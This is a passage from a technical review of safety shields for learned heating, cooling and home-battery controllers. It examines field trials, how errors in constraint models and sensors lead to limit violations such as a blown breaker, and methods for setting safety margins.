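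| Lin and colleagues | about 480 hours of operation | the building's original control | 6.5% in the first week, 15.0% in the last |
| Silvestri and colleagues | about 7 weeks, two learned controllers | six days of rule-based control | 9% less cooling with one, more cooling with the other |
| Mulayim and colleagues | 1 month | ordinary control in an earlier winter | 20.9%, or 8.0% adjusted for indoor temperature |

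Luo and colleagues' trial has the strongest design. They alternated the two controllers by day so that both ran in similar weather, and they compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The engineers had also tuned the old rules beforehand, which made the saving harder to achieve. One weakness is that they excluded only the first two hours after each change of controller, although a building stores heat from one day to the next.

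Milder weather may account for part of the 15.0% saving in Lin and colleagues' last week, when it was 1.1 °C warmer outside than in the comparison period. The 6.5% saving in the first week is probably more reliable, because it was slightly colder outside and warmer inside than in the comparison period, both of which increase the need for heating.

In the Indiana house, the 95% confidence interval for energy savings was 2.6% to 38.3% for the learner and 4.4% to 30.9% for the planner, so both very likely saved energy. Khabbazi and colleagues found such intervals in only 9% of the papers they reviewed.

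They also judged that 71% of the papers used methods that may make the savings unreliable. Some compared a real building with a simulated one. Others lasted less than a week, so the new controller could use up heat that the old one had stored in the walls and leave the old one to replace it. Many controlled only part of a building, and in commercial buildings these trials reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for trials in whole buildings.

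Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) show where the extra saving comes from in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*. They simulated a winter in a two-storey house with a heat pump on each floor and a planner controlling only the ground floor. The ground floor's heating cost fell by $103. But the planner had let the ground floor get colder, so heat flowed down through the ceiling, and heating the upper floor cost $41 more. The whole house saved $62, so measuring only the ground floor would have overstated the saving by 65%.

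With a flat electricity price, the ground floor appeared to save $83, but the whole house saved only $29. For slowly changing prices, Khabbazi and Kircher estimate the overstatement, relative to the real saving, with a simple ratio. They divide the heat that flows between the controlled and uncontrolled parts of the house, per degree of temperature difference, by the heat that flows from the controlled part to the outside. The ratio is 1.9 in their house, so the apparent saving can be almost three times the real one.

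The same error can occur in the other direction in Silvestri and colleagues' office, since a cooled room can draw on cooler neighbours. On one August day, the occupants opened the door to a room at about 22 °C, and the office cooled so sharply that the controller shut its valve. The room next door was then cooling the office, so the shut valve did not mean that the cooling took no energy.

After removing the doubtful tests, Khabbazi and colleagues found average cost savings of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. These figures cover some learners but mostly planners.

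### What the trials support

The field evidence is therefore better for learned controllers than for shields. Several learned controllers have worked in real buildings with limits on their actions, and the savings are probably real, though smaller than the headline figures. None of these trials isolates the effect of a non-learned check on each action, so the best evidence for that effect still comes from simulations.

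Limits on actions are the easier case, because a comparison with a number needs no field trial to show that it works. A trial can show whether the limited action has the intended effect. At one of Luo and colleagues' plants, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, so the learned controller requested water at 47 °F and got 45 °F, the maximum allowed in the pipe. If an engineer had assumed that the sensors agreed and capped the request at 45 °F, the chiller would have wasted energy making the water colder than necessary. If the chiller's sensor had read lower than the pipe's, the same cap would have let the water get too warm.

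Some field evidence suggests that a controller can use predictions to stay within a firm equipment limit, though the evidence comes from a planner rather than a shield. Khabbazi and colleagues list a 31-day trial in a house in West Lafayette, Indiana, in which model predictive control (MPC) kept the whole home's current below 100 amperes. A shield would make much the same kind of prediction. The trial had no comparison, so it doesn't show how often the current would have exceeded the limit without MPC.

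These trials are also too short to rule out rare failures. The learned controller described earlier, which exceeds its breaker's limit once in 10,000 quarter-hour decisions, would have about a 75% chance of completing a 30-day trial without tripping the breaker. Researchers would have to run it for about 310 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a trip. A month is enough to find out whether a house is usually too cold, but for a limit that must never be broken, engineers have to rely on the check itself and on tests that deliberately provoke failures.

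Cost will probably decide how elaborate these checks become. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing their planner in another house would take nine engineer-days and installing their learner would take six, including four days in each case for sensors and connections. A single day can cost more than $1,000, equal to several years of energy savings in a typical home. The three-day difference comes from the building model and the tuning, so a shield that needs a planner's model could erase it.

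## What happens when the shield's model is wrong?

In the example room, the one-step shield raised a proposed 2 kW to 3.56 kW so that the room would be at exactly 20 °C an hour later. It assumed a heat loss of 0.2 kW/K. Suppose the true heat loss is 0.25 kW/K because the window frames are draughty. Then

T′ = 20.3 + (1/5) × (3.56 − 0.25 × 25.3) = 19.75 °C

The room's temperature breaks the limit even though the shield checked the action and solved its equation correctly. Keeping the room at 20 °C would have taken about 4.8 kW.

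Fresh measurements keep the error from building up. At 0 °C outside, a shield that measures the room temperature every hour holds it at about 19.8 °C, because it requires more heat once the room is below the limit. That still adds nearly 5 K h of violation a day. A shield that predicts further ahead depends more on its model. If it predicted a steady 20 °C and approved five hours of heating at 4 kW in the same weather, the room would end up at 19.1 °C.

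Because the shield's model understates heat loss, it also overstates what the heater can do. In the model, 6 kW can hold the room at 20 °C down to −10 °C outside, but the true limit is −4 °C. At −5 °C, no controller can keep this room at 20 °C indefinitely. A predictive filter that treats any plan ending in the comfort band as safe would therefore approve plans that no controller could continue without eventually leaving the band.

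Errors of this size are common. For their trial in the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues fitted the same simple model twice, once for the planner and once for the learner, with data from different winters. The first fit gave a heat loss to the outside of 0.49 kW/K and the second 0.93 kW/K. The model also contains a heat store at a fixed temperature, 20.6 °C in the first fit and 26.3 °C in the second, and the warmer store partly makes up for the higher loss. Without heat from sunshine or appliances, both fits imply the house needs about 5.3 kW to stay at 20 °C when it is 8 °C outside. At −10 °C, the first implies 14 kW and the second 22 kW. The planner had a separate estimate of other heat gains, which would shift its figures somewhat. Even so, the two models agree best in mild weather, when a temperature limit is easy to meet.

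On test data, the two models' predictions for the next hour were typically wrong by 0.41 °C and 0.64 °C, so an error of 0.25 °C would have been good by comparison. The learner's training data came mostly from weeks when the thermostat stayed at one setting, which gives little information about how the house warms and cools. Mulayim and colleagues considered both models accurate enough for control, and both controllers did save energy, but keeping to a limit requires more accuracy than saving energy does.

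### Why small errors matter at the limit

A controller that saves energy settles at the lower edge of the comfort band. Suppose the constraint model's hourly errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 K. If the controller aims for exactly 20 °C, the lower edge, the room is too cold in half of all hours. If it aims for 20.5 °C, the room is too cold in about one hour in 160.

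When the shield's model is wrong, the loss of comfort is slight, about 2 K h a day. Errors are more serious when the limit protects equipment. A controller that plans to use all the power a breaker allows will also exceed the breaker's rating about half the time, and whether the breaker trips depends on how far and for how long.

Optimisation can push the share of violations above half. Suppose the room has two heaters, and the constraint model overestimates the output of one by 10% and underestimates the other's by 10%. These errors cancel on average, but the shield requires less electricity when the overestimated heater is running, so a learner rewarded for saving energy will come to use that one. At −5 °C outside, that heater supplies 4.5 kW where the model predicts 5 kW, and a room that starts the hour at 20 °C ends it about 0.1 K too cold. More training makes the learner better at finding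 such errors, unless its reward also penalises violations.

Shi and Jones tested their planner in an occupied Swiss house with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The lower temperature limit was 21.5 °C in dull weather and less in sunshine. The heat pump's own controls kept the house at 22.1 °C on average, and over six days it was below the limit by an average of 0.008 K. An ordinary planner with no margin kept the house at 21.3–21.7 °C. Its average violation was 0.02 K with a heavy penalty for violations and 0.21 K with a light one. Shi and Jones name errors in the model and the weather forecast among the usual causes of such violations. Some of the violation was planned, since a light penalty makes it worthwhile, and each planner run lasted only two days, in different weather. But the heat pump's own controls had smaller violations because they kept the house warmer, not because they had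 a better model.

### A blown breaker in a test of home batteries

The most detailed account of a shield with a wrong model concerns household batteries and car charging, not heating. For *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) built four copies of a Belgian house's electrical circuit, each with a real battery, solar panels and an official grid meter. They used electric heaters on dimmers to imitate a household's recorded consumption and a charging car.

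The trial compared four controllers, which set the battery and the car charger every 15 minutes. One followed simple rules, one was an MPC planner, and one was a reinforcement learner that kept training throughout. The fourth was a decision tree, a short set of if-then rules that a search program had selected in simulation. The controllers swapped houses every afternoon for 48 days, so each spent 12 days in each house.

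Every five seconds, a shield projected the current settings onto the allowed ones. Its constraint model was mostly a sum:

grid power = household load + car charging − solar power − battery output

In three of the houses, the result had to stay below 9.2 kW, the rating of the main breaker. This constraint model is about as simple as one can be, because it doesn't include walls or floors that warm and cool slowly and doesn't need a weather forecast.

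The shield still wrongly assumed that the heaters had a power factor of 1, meaning that all of their apparent power (voltage times current) did useful work. The dimmed heaters had a lower power factor because their current was out of step with the voltage, so they drew more current than their power consumption suggested. A breaker responds to current, and measurements showed that the breaker's 9.2 kVA of apparent power corresponded to only about 8.7 kW. A house drawing the permitted 9.2 kW was therefore overloading its breaker by about 6%. In one house, the overload lasted long enough to blow the main breaker.

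On 21 May, almost six weeks into the trial, Ruddick and colleagues rewrote the limit in terms of apparent power. The dimmers were part of the test equipment, so an ordinary house might not have had quite this problem. The mistake is easy to repeat, though, because controllers usually plan in kilowatts.

The batteries caused more trouble. The constraint model let a battery discharge until it was empty, but two batteries stopped at 5% charge, and one of those also lost 500 W of output at 10%. If another stopped discharging below 10%, it had to charge back above 10% before it could discharge again. The researchers found none of this in the manufacturers' documents.

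Suppose the car is taking 7.4 kW and the household 3 kW, while the battery supplies 2 kW. The grid supplies the remaining 8.4 kW, which is allowed. If the battery cuts out, the grid has to supply 10.4 kW, but a shield whose model still includes the battery's 2 kW won't slow the car. MPC used the same battery model, so it planned to use power the battery wasn't supplying, and the shield allowed the plan.

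The remaining excess came mainly from measurements. The heaters stood outdoors and drew different amounts of power when cold and when hot, which caused errors of 150–200 W. Readings also came from several systems whose clocks and sampling rates did not match. If a cloud cuts solar output by 3 kW and the reading is ten seconds old, the shield allows 3 kW too much for those ten seconds. In normal operation, the equations themselves were accurate to within 10–20 W.

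The table gives the total energy each controller drew above the grid limit, and its electricity cost for the whole trial.

| Controller | Above the grid limit (Wh) | Cost (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 593.9 | 216.1 |
| Simple rules | 408.4 | 171.7 |
| MPC | 295.5 | 172.8 |
| Decision tree | 27.1 | 171.7 |

These amounts are small. The learner's total equals an excess of 1 kW for 36 minutes, spread over a combined 48 days of operation across the houses. All four controllers ran behind the shield, so the trial doesn't show how much larger the excess would have been without it. The total also includes only active power above 9.2 kW, so a house drawing a steady 9.1 kW could overload its breaker without adding to it.

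All four controllers had the same shield with the same faults, yet the learner's excess was 22 times the decision tree's. The tree seldom came near the limit because it mostly charged the car slowly and its search had accounted for a tariff that penalises peaks. The learner tried charging the car and the battery at high power together. Rule-based control always charged the car at full power and often had an empty battery when the household load was high. The trial also required every battery to be full by three in the afternoon, which added to the load at the end of each test day. The comparison fits the argument about operating at the limit, and staying away from the limit cost nothing extra here.

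Ruddick and colleagues conclude that a shield makes it safe to train a learner in a real installation if the constraint functions are accurate, but that specifying those functions remains error-prone. They add that a shield needs fewer equations than a planner because it leaves out everything to do with cost, so there are fewer chances to make mistakes.

### Conditions the model leaves out

An engineer can correct a wrong heat loss value in the model by changing one number, but if the model leaves out a quantity, no single number is right for all conditions.

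Pergantis, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning*, measured the effect of such a gap in the Indiana house during summer. An air conditioner uses part of its power to condense water out of the air, and that part does not lower the temperature. One version of their planner assumed that humidity stayed constant and that 86% of the cooling went into lowering the temperature. Another predicted how humidity would change. They ran each version for seven hot days, with the goal of keeping the heat pump below 2.5 kW between 4 and 8 p.m.

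With constant humidity, the heat pump exceeded the limit for 54 minutes a day, by 0.8 kW on average. With predicted humidity, it exceeded the limit for 11 minutes, by 0.3 kW. Both versions allowed the heat pump to exceed the limit, with the same penalty of ten times the electricity price.

The true share averaged 79%. Using 86% makes a real draw of 2.72 kW look like 2.5 kW. This error explains only about a quarter of the average excess, so correcting the share would not have removed the excess. The rest presumably came from changes in humidity during the day and from other errors in the model.

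In separate tests that aimed only to reduce costs, the two versions used almost the same energy for a given difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. A building model can therefore pass a test on energy savings and still be unfit to enforce a power limit. Even with the poor model, the planner helped, since without it the heat pump exceeded 2.5 kW for 90 minutes a day.

A heating shield that uses only the air temperature has a similar gap. At 20 °C, it makes the same prediction for a room that has been warm all day and for one that was reheated an hour ago, although the second will cool faster because its walls are still cold.

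Typical error, the usual measure of model quality, can hide these faults. Pergantis and colleagues' first building model missed the peaks in electricity use, so they adjusted it by hand before the power-limit tests. The new model predicted the peaks much better, but its typical error over all hours rose from 1.2 to 1.4 kW. An engineer who chose by typical error would have kept the first model, which was worse for enforcing a power limit. A shield needs accurate predictions in the hours near the limit, which may be a small part of the data.

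Overloading a breaker is also a risk in heating. *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024) describes a field test, reportedly the first, of a controller that limits a whole home's current. The controller coordinated several appliances in an all-electric house in a cold climate. This is the trial mentioned earlier, in which a planner kept the current below 100 amperes. Because the limit was on current, the designers could tell what the breaker would carry without assuming a power factor.

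Even an exact model does not prevent every failure. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter for robot policies in simulation, using the simulator itself as the constraint model. The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and test. However, in one combination it reached only 63.4%, up from 40.4%, and the filter caused up to seven runs per combination to become unsafe when they would have been safe without it.

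### Wrong and outdated measurements

A shield also needs to know the current state. Pergantis and colleagues report that good thermostats are typically accurate to within 0.5 °C. If the example room's sensor reads 0.5 °C too high, even a shield with a perfect heat balance will hold the room at 19.5 °C while recording 20 °C.

The sensor's position also matters. In the Indiana house, the planner and the learner used the air temperature in the return duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. Mulayim and colleagues found that the thermostat often reached its target early and stopped the heating, so the heat pump used less energy than the learner had predicted. The duct draws in air from near the floor, where it is slightly cooler than in the rest of the house. In winter this error is safe, because the controller heats a little more than necessary. In summer the same low reading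 makes the controller register a comfortable temperature when the house is too warm.

Old readings can do more harm than inaccurate ones. When the thermostat in that house lost its connection during the summer tests, the manufacturer's online service kept supplying the last reading as if it were current. If this happened when the example room was at 20.3 °C, with −5 °C outside and a learned controller that always proposed too little heat, the shield would calculate 3.56 kW every hour from that reading. Every action would pass the shield's check, but the room would fall to 18.2 °C after eight hours and 15.6 °C after a day.

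Gaps in the data can also cause errors after the connection returns. In the Belgian trial, one house's meter failed for 20 hours. The MPC software later received the remaining readings in the wrong order, predicted several hundred watts of solar power at midnight and charged the car too fast.

One response is to avoid using a building model. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, point out that earlier filters for heating relied on physical models or handcrafted rules. Their filter enforces a cap on heating energy during a period set by the grid operator. At each step it divides the remaining energy by the remaining time, so with 6 kWh left for three hours, the average must be 2 kW. It then uses the room temperature and the electricity price to adjust how closely the heating must follow this average.

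In simulations of a Swiss apartment, the heating always kept to the cap, with slightly more discomfort than without the filter. The filter can enforce the cap because it limits energy, which a meter can measure directly. The filter does not guarantee a minimum temperature, and keeping to the cap depends on a correct meter reading and on knowing how much energy each valve setting uses. Since the tests were simulations, they don't show how well the filter works when the reading or the energy estimate is wrong.

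### Which errors a log of interventions would reveal

Most shields can log each proposal and the action that replaced it. The log is useful for detecting a shield that is too strict, because it includes the unnecessary corrections. It is less useful for detecting one that is too lenient, because it omits corrections the shield failed to make.

| Error | Corrections in the log | What would reveal it |
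|---|---|---|
| Heat loss set too high | More than necessary | A room that is regularly warmer than predicted |
| Heat loss set too low | Too few or too small | A room that is regularly colder than predicted |
| Humidity or wall temperature missing | Too few in some conditions | Prediction errors that vary with the weather or recent heating |
| Limit on power instead of current | Nothing unusual | A separate measurement of current |
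| Sensor reads too high | Too few or too small | A second sensor |
| Reading frozen | Much the same one every hour | The time at which the sensor took the reading |
| Error shared with a planner | Possibly none | Comparing the equipment's planned and measured output |

The log becomes much more useful if it also contains each prediction and the next measurement. In the draughty room, the shield predicts 20 °C and the sensor then reads 19.75 °C. The difference of a quarter of a degree corresponds to 1.27 kWh of heat over the hour, and dividing this by the temperature difference of 25.3 K gives the 0.05 kW/K of heat loss missing from the model. An open door could explain one such hour, but a week of them suggests that the model's heat-loss value is too low.

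This comparison can also mislead. With the frozen thermostat, the shield predicts 20 °C every hour and then receives a reading of 20.3 °C, so the room appears to hold its heat better than the model assumes. An engineer who trusted the readings would lower the model's heat loss from 0.2 to about 0.14 kW/K, and the shield would then allow even less heating in a room that is already too cold.

In the blown-breaker case, even a complete log would have looked normal. Breakers trip on current, but the predictions and measurements covered only active power, so the predictions could be correct to within a few watts while the current was too high.

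The shield's corrections helped reveal the battery error despite its shared origin. MPC had planned within the grid limit and should have needed few corrections, so Ruddick and colleagues were surprised by how many there were. The shield checked the latest measurements every five seconds and sometimes intervened after a battery had delivered less than planned. The unexpected number of corrections prompted them to examine the raw data, where they found the undocumented behaviour. The same data included cases in which grid power exceeded the limit and the shield did not intervene, because its model still assumed the battery would deliver as planned.

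## How can a shield allow for errors in its own model?

An engineer can estimate the typical size of the constraint model's errors from a log of predictions and measurements. The simplest way to allow for these errors is to add a margin to the minimum temperature. If the shield enforces 20.4 °C instead of 20 °C, the room stays at or above 20 °C even when a prediction is 0.4 K too high. Most of the more elaborate remedies are ways to choose the margin or change it while the heating runs.

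### What a margin costs

Suppose the engineer knows only that the example room's heat loss lies between 0.2 and 0.25 kW/K. With the room at 20.3 °C and −5 °C outside, a shield that assumes 0.2 requires 3.56 kW. To cover the whole range it has to calculate with 0.25:

0.25 × 25.3 − 5 × 0.3 = 4.83 kW

If the true heat loss is 0.25, the room ends the hour at exactly 20 °C. If it is 0.2, the room ends the hour at 20.25 °C and stays there. Keeping the room a quarter of a degree warmer takes an extra 0.05 kW, about 1% of the heating, so the margin uses much less extra energy than the jump from 3.56 to 4.83 kW suggests. Most of the extra heat from the first hour is still in the room afterwards.

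The larger drawback is that the shield has to rule out plans that would work in the actual house. If the heat loss is 0.25, the heater cannot keep the room at 20 °C when the outside temperature is below −4 °C. A predictive safety filter that must keep the room within its temperature band indefinitely, for every heat loss in the range, would therefore find no acceptable plan at −5 °C, even if the heater could easily keep the actual house warm enough.

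Other errors vary from hour to hour. If they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 K, no margin covers all of them, because a normal distribution has no largest value. The engineer therefore has to choose the share of hours in which the room may be too cold. If the controller always settles at the tightened limit, keeping that share to 5% requires a margin of 1.645 × 0.25 = 0.41 K, which raises energy use by about 2 kWh a day. Keeping it to one hour in 10,000 requires a margin of 0.93 K.

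The second figure relies heavily on the normal distribution. If somebody airs the room for one hour in fifty, cooling it by an extra 1 K, the room is too cold in 7% of hours instead of 5% with the 0.41 K margin. With the 0.93 K margin, it is too cold in 1.2% of hours, more than a hundred times the planned rate.

Margins also have to grow with the length of the plan. If the hourly errors are independent, they add up to a standard deviation of 0.83 K after a day, and the 5% margin becomes 1.36 K. A planner that measures the room again every hour can avoid most of this growth by planning for later corrections, but only if the heater has enough spare power to make them.

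### Worst cases and permitted shares

Control engineers have two standard ways of building margins into a plan. Robust control requires the limits to hold for every error in a stated set, however unlikely. Chance-constrained control instead caps the probability of a violation, which requires knowing how likely each error is. The usual versions apply that cap at every step, so a night without violations doesn't permit more of them on a difficult morning, and some of the allowance goes unused.

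*Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (Shi and Jones, 2025) compares the costs of two control methods in an artificial system with two state variables and random disturbances of up to three standard deviations. One method was given the exact distribution of the disturbances, while the other adjusted its margin based on measured violations. The table gives each controller's cost as a multiple of the cost of a controller that ignored the limits and broke them 49% of the time.

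| Permitted share of steps outside the limits | Known distribution | Feedback from violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A standard robust controller cost 12.5 times as much as the controller without limits. Allowing violations of the limits in a tenth of the steps removed most of that cost. The system was deliberately hard to control, with disturbances that are large compared with the limits, so the multiples would be far smaller in a house. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Shi, Salzmann and Jones, 2026) cites an office where a planner with worst-case margins still cut operating costs by at least 24%.

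### Several models instead of one

An engineer who doesn't know how large the errors are can fit several models to the data and see how much they disagree. Suppose five models predict that the room will be at 20.3, 20.3, 20.2, 20.2 and 19.9 °C in an hour. A shield that uses the average, 20.18 °C, allows the action. The cooling-plant filter described earlier used the average with a margin of one standard deviation, which gives just over 20 °C here, so it would also allow the action. A shield that uses the worst prediction, 19.9 °C, blocks it.

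*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-prediction rule in a predictive safety filter. Five small neural networks each predict a path for the plant with a band of uncertainty around it, and the filter accepts a plan only if all five bands stay within the limits. The networks are first trained on 8,000 measurements from a safe but poorly performing controller. In four simulated tasks, including a pendulum and a drone, the filter led to far fewer violations than other safe-learning methods. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters that were 20% wrong, reduced violations by about another factor of ten and eliminated them in the pendulum task.

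The guarantee assumes that at least one of the five bands contains the real path at every step. Gronauer and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, because a network is accurate only where it has data. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, and their agreement then gives false confidence. Luo and colleagues, who screened 100,000 candidate actions at each step in this way, likewise state that the measured limits hold if the prediction model is correct.

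Requiring a plan to satisfy all five networks makes the filter more cautious, because one badly fitted network is enough to block a sensible action. Sometimes no plan satisfies all five. This happened in at most 2% of steps in most tasks, but in about 39% in the worst run with a simulated robot arm. The filter then follows the rest of its last accepted plan. If it still hasn't found a new plan when that one runs out, it replaces the firm limits with penalties for exceeding them.

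### Correcting the model during operation

A margin has to cover an error for as long as the error lasts, so correcting the model should be better. In *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023) argue that even a shield's few equations are hard to get right in advance. An energy balance, for example, has to include every source and use of energy, and equipment becomes less efficient with age. Their shield therefore re-estimates its constraint functions as new data arrive.

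In a simulated energy system, a learner behind this shield ended up with 104.9% of an unshielded learner's score, compared with 103.4% behind a fixed projection. The improvement is small, and re-estimation may not account for all of it, because the adaptive version also switched to a rule-based fallback when the nearest allowed action was far from the proposal. The fallback alone raised the score at the start of training from 86.1% to 92.4%.

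In the Belgian battery trial, Ruddick and colleagues used the version that has the fallback but keeps its equations fixed. Re-estimating the equations might have revealed the batteries' undocumented cut-offs, which affected the measured power, but it could not have revealed that the power factor was wrong, because the shield had no measurement of current.

In the example room, the shield re-estimates the heat loss after each hour. It divides the heat that the room lost by the temperature difference, then moves its value for the heat loss a tenth of the way towards the result. In the draughty room, this closes 92% of the gap between 0.2 and 0.25 within a day.

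The same calculation also adjusts the estimate when the data are misleading. If sunshine adds 1 kW of heat for six hours, the room appears to lose less heat than it does, and the estimate falls from 0.2 to about 0.18 kW/K. In the first hour after sunset, the shield then requires almost 0.5 kW too little heating.

A frozen sensor is much worse. Suppose the thermostat keeps reporting 20.3 °C, the learned controller always proposes too little heat, and the shield re-estimates the heat loss in full every hour. The shield first requires 3.56 kW. Because the reading doesn't change, the room appears to have lost only 3.56 kW, so the shield requires 2.06 kW in the next hour, 0.56 kW in the hour after that, and then no heat. After eight hours the room is at 14.2 °C, compared with 18.2 °C behind a shield that never adapts.

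Slower updates delay this collapse, and checking the time of each reading prevents it. An engineer can also limit the estimate to a plausible range, such as 0.15 to 0.3 kW/K, but then the shield's reliability depends on how accurate that range is.

### Letting violations set the margin

The feedback method in the table above leaves the model alone and adjusts the margin. The engineer chooses the share of time p that the room may spend outside its band, and the software keeps a running credit:

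credit ← credit + g × (p − v)

Here v is 1 if the room is outside the band at that step and 0 if it is inside, and g sets the speed of the adjustment. With p at 5% and g at 0.1, each violation lowers the credit by 0.095 and each quarter-hour in the band raises it by 0.005, so it takes almost five hours in the band to make up for one violation.

The credit determines the margin. When the credit is 1 or more, there is no margin. When it is 0.05, the margin is large enough to have covered 95% of the errors in past data. Setting a margin from past errors in this way is called conformal prediction. If the credit reaches zero, or the temperature leaves a much wider range such as 15–30 °C, a backup controller takes over. In the tests by Shi, Salzmann and Jones, the backup was the building's ordinary control.

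Adding up the updates over t steps shows why a poor model does so little damage:

share of time outside = p + (starting credit − present credit) / (g × t)

No term in this equation describes the building. As long as the credit never falls below some fixed level, the last term shrinks towards zero and the share approaches p or less. A bad model uses up credit faster, which widens the margin. When it is 0 °C outside, a margin of 0.2 K is enough to keep the draughty room at 20 °C, and the feedback can reach a suitable margin even if nobody knows that the window frames leak.

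The proof requires a backup controller that keeps the share of violations below the permitted level over any sufficiently long period. Ordinary heating can usually do this unless the weather is too cold for the heater. The guarantee also tightens slowly. If the backup needs up to a day to bring the share down to 5%, the proof allows the average share to be 6.9 percentage points too high after two weeks and half a point too high after six months.

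In practice, the method did much better than that. Shi and colleagues tested it for 76 days between May and August 2024 in a 600 m² lecture hall on their campus in Lausanne. The planner controlled a heat pump at 15-minute intervals, using a model fitted to a few days of data. With a bound of 2.5%, the share of time outside the band settled at about 2.5% over 19 days of changeable weather. In separate summer weeks with bounds of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the share again moved towards whichever bound was set.

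The savings are estimated from days with similar outdoor temperatures. With the 5% bound, the hall was outside its band 5.0% of the time over six days and used 20.5% less electricity than over four days of ordinary control. With the 10% bound, it was outside the band 8.3% of the time and used 24.3% less. These were cooling days, so the results are weak evidence about heating. Ordinary control also aimed for 23 °C when the limit was 25 °C, so much of the saving probably came from letting the hall get warmer. Any controller that worked close to the limit could have achieved that part of the saving, but the feedback made it possible to do so with a known amount of discomfort.

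Simulations of three heated buildings separate the two effects better. With the 5% bound, the planner used 11% to 30% less energy than ordinary control. It used only 3% to 4% more energy than the same planner without a margin, and spent 73% to 80% less time outside the band.

The credit can also build up too far. After a month of mild weather without a violation, a controller with a 5% bound has enough credit to run without any margin through 35 hours of violations. This keeps the average within its bound but would annoy the occupants during the first cold spell. Capping the credit would prevent this but use somewhat more energy.

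### Budgets in Kelvin-hours

Counting the steps outside the band treats a dip of 0.1 K the same as one of 3 K. In the three simulated buildings, discomfort ranged from 0.03 to 0.88 K h even though the share of time outside the band was nearly the same. In later work, Shi and Jones therefore replaced the count with the Kelvin-hour budget mentioned earlier. Each step adds the budgeted amount to an account and subtracts the measured violation.

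With the settings used, each kelvin-hour left in the account lowers the temperature limit by one kelvin. Suppose the limit is 21 °C and the margin, which covers 98% of past errors, is 0.4 K. With an empty or overdrawn account, the planner aims to stay above 21.4 °C. With 0.4 K h saved, it aims for 21 °C, and with 1.4 K h, for 20 °C, the lowest the simulated version could go. This design has no backup controller, and the evidence for it comes from tests, not a proof.

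The simulations of the Brussels house used four different models, two refitted every hour and two fixed. With a budget that allowed an average deviation of 0.08 K outside the band, the average deviation was about 0.079 K with every model. Noisier sensors and worse forecasts left the discomfort almost unchanged but raised energy use by about 4%, so the feedback turned forecast errors into higher energy use instead of colder rooms. With a looser budget of 0.2 K under the same conditions, the average was only 0.17 K, because the cap of 1 K kept the planner from using the rest of the budget.

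They then ran it for three periods of six days in the occupied Swiss house, where the cap was 0.5 K.

| Dates in 2026 | Budget (average K below the limit) | Measured (K) | Heating (kWh a day) | Average outdoors (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 March | 0.060 | 0.058 | 83.9 | 6.3 |
| 11–17 May | 0.120 | 0.111 | 62.6 | 9.7 |
| 13–19 April | 0.200 | 0.114 | 27.3 | 12.6 |

Two runs ended just below their budgets, one despite a window being opened on about the fourth day. The April run left almost half its budget unused because the weather was so mild that the house barely cooled with the heating nearly off. Shi and Jones claim no energy saving from these runs because the weather differed too much between them. Six days is also short for a method that works on averages, though the simulations covered two weeks and their results agree with those from the house.

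Neither design is a shield on a learned controller, because both use a planner as the controller. A shield could use the same rule to set its margin, but only for certain limits. First, the software must be able to observe the violations. If the sensor reads 0.5 °C too high, the account shows a violation rate of 5% even though the room is too cold nearly all the time. Damage that appears years later, such as compressor wear, never enters the account.

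The violations must also be tolerable, because the method learns from them. A comfort bound that allows violations in 5% of quarter-hours gives the method about five a day. If a breaker may trip only once in 10,000 quarter-hours, the method gets one violation every three and a half months, and each one leaves the house without power. The engineer therefore has to set the margin for such a limit before the first violation, and the ways of doing this depend on the model.

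### Sampling possible futures

Approximate model-based shielding tries to estimate risk when no reliable model exists beforehand. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, train a neural network to predict how the surroundings respond to actions. At each step, the shield uses this network to generate many possible futures under the learned controller and counts how many stay safe. If too few do, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

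They prove how many futures the shield needs. To get within ε of the true probability of staying safe, with confidence 1 − δ, it must generate at least

m = (2 / ε²) × ln(2 / δ)

For an error of ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, this comes to 1,060 futures, which is easy for a computer. The condition on the model is harder to meet. In every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) between its predicted distribution and the real one must be at most ε²/(2n²), where n is the number of steps ahead.

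Suppose the hourly temperature in the example room varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.25 K, and the model has that spread right. Its average prediction may then be wrong by at most 0.25 × ε / n. For 24 hours and an ε of 0.1, that limit is about 0.001 K, whereas the model of the draughty room is wrong by 0.25 K. Generating more futures from that model makes its estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

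Goodall and Belardinelli describe the condition as quite strong, and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. In three simulated navigation tasks, their shielded learners had at most roughly half as many violations during training as a learner with a Lagrange multiplier. In one task, the learner with the multiplier had about 25,000 violations, and the shielded learners had between 9,400 and 13,900. That reduction is useful for training in a simulator but far too small for a circuit breaker. The shielded learners also improved more slowly.

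### Errors outside the assumed set

These guarantees cover only the errors the designer allowed for, whether through a range of heat losses, a distribution, a group of networks or a backup controller that can handle them. A shield can be very reliable when the errors stay within those limits. The projection method PROF kept voltages within their limits for more than half a million steps of inverter control, but Chen and colleagues, who developed it, write that its success depends fundamentally on the quality of the approximate model.

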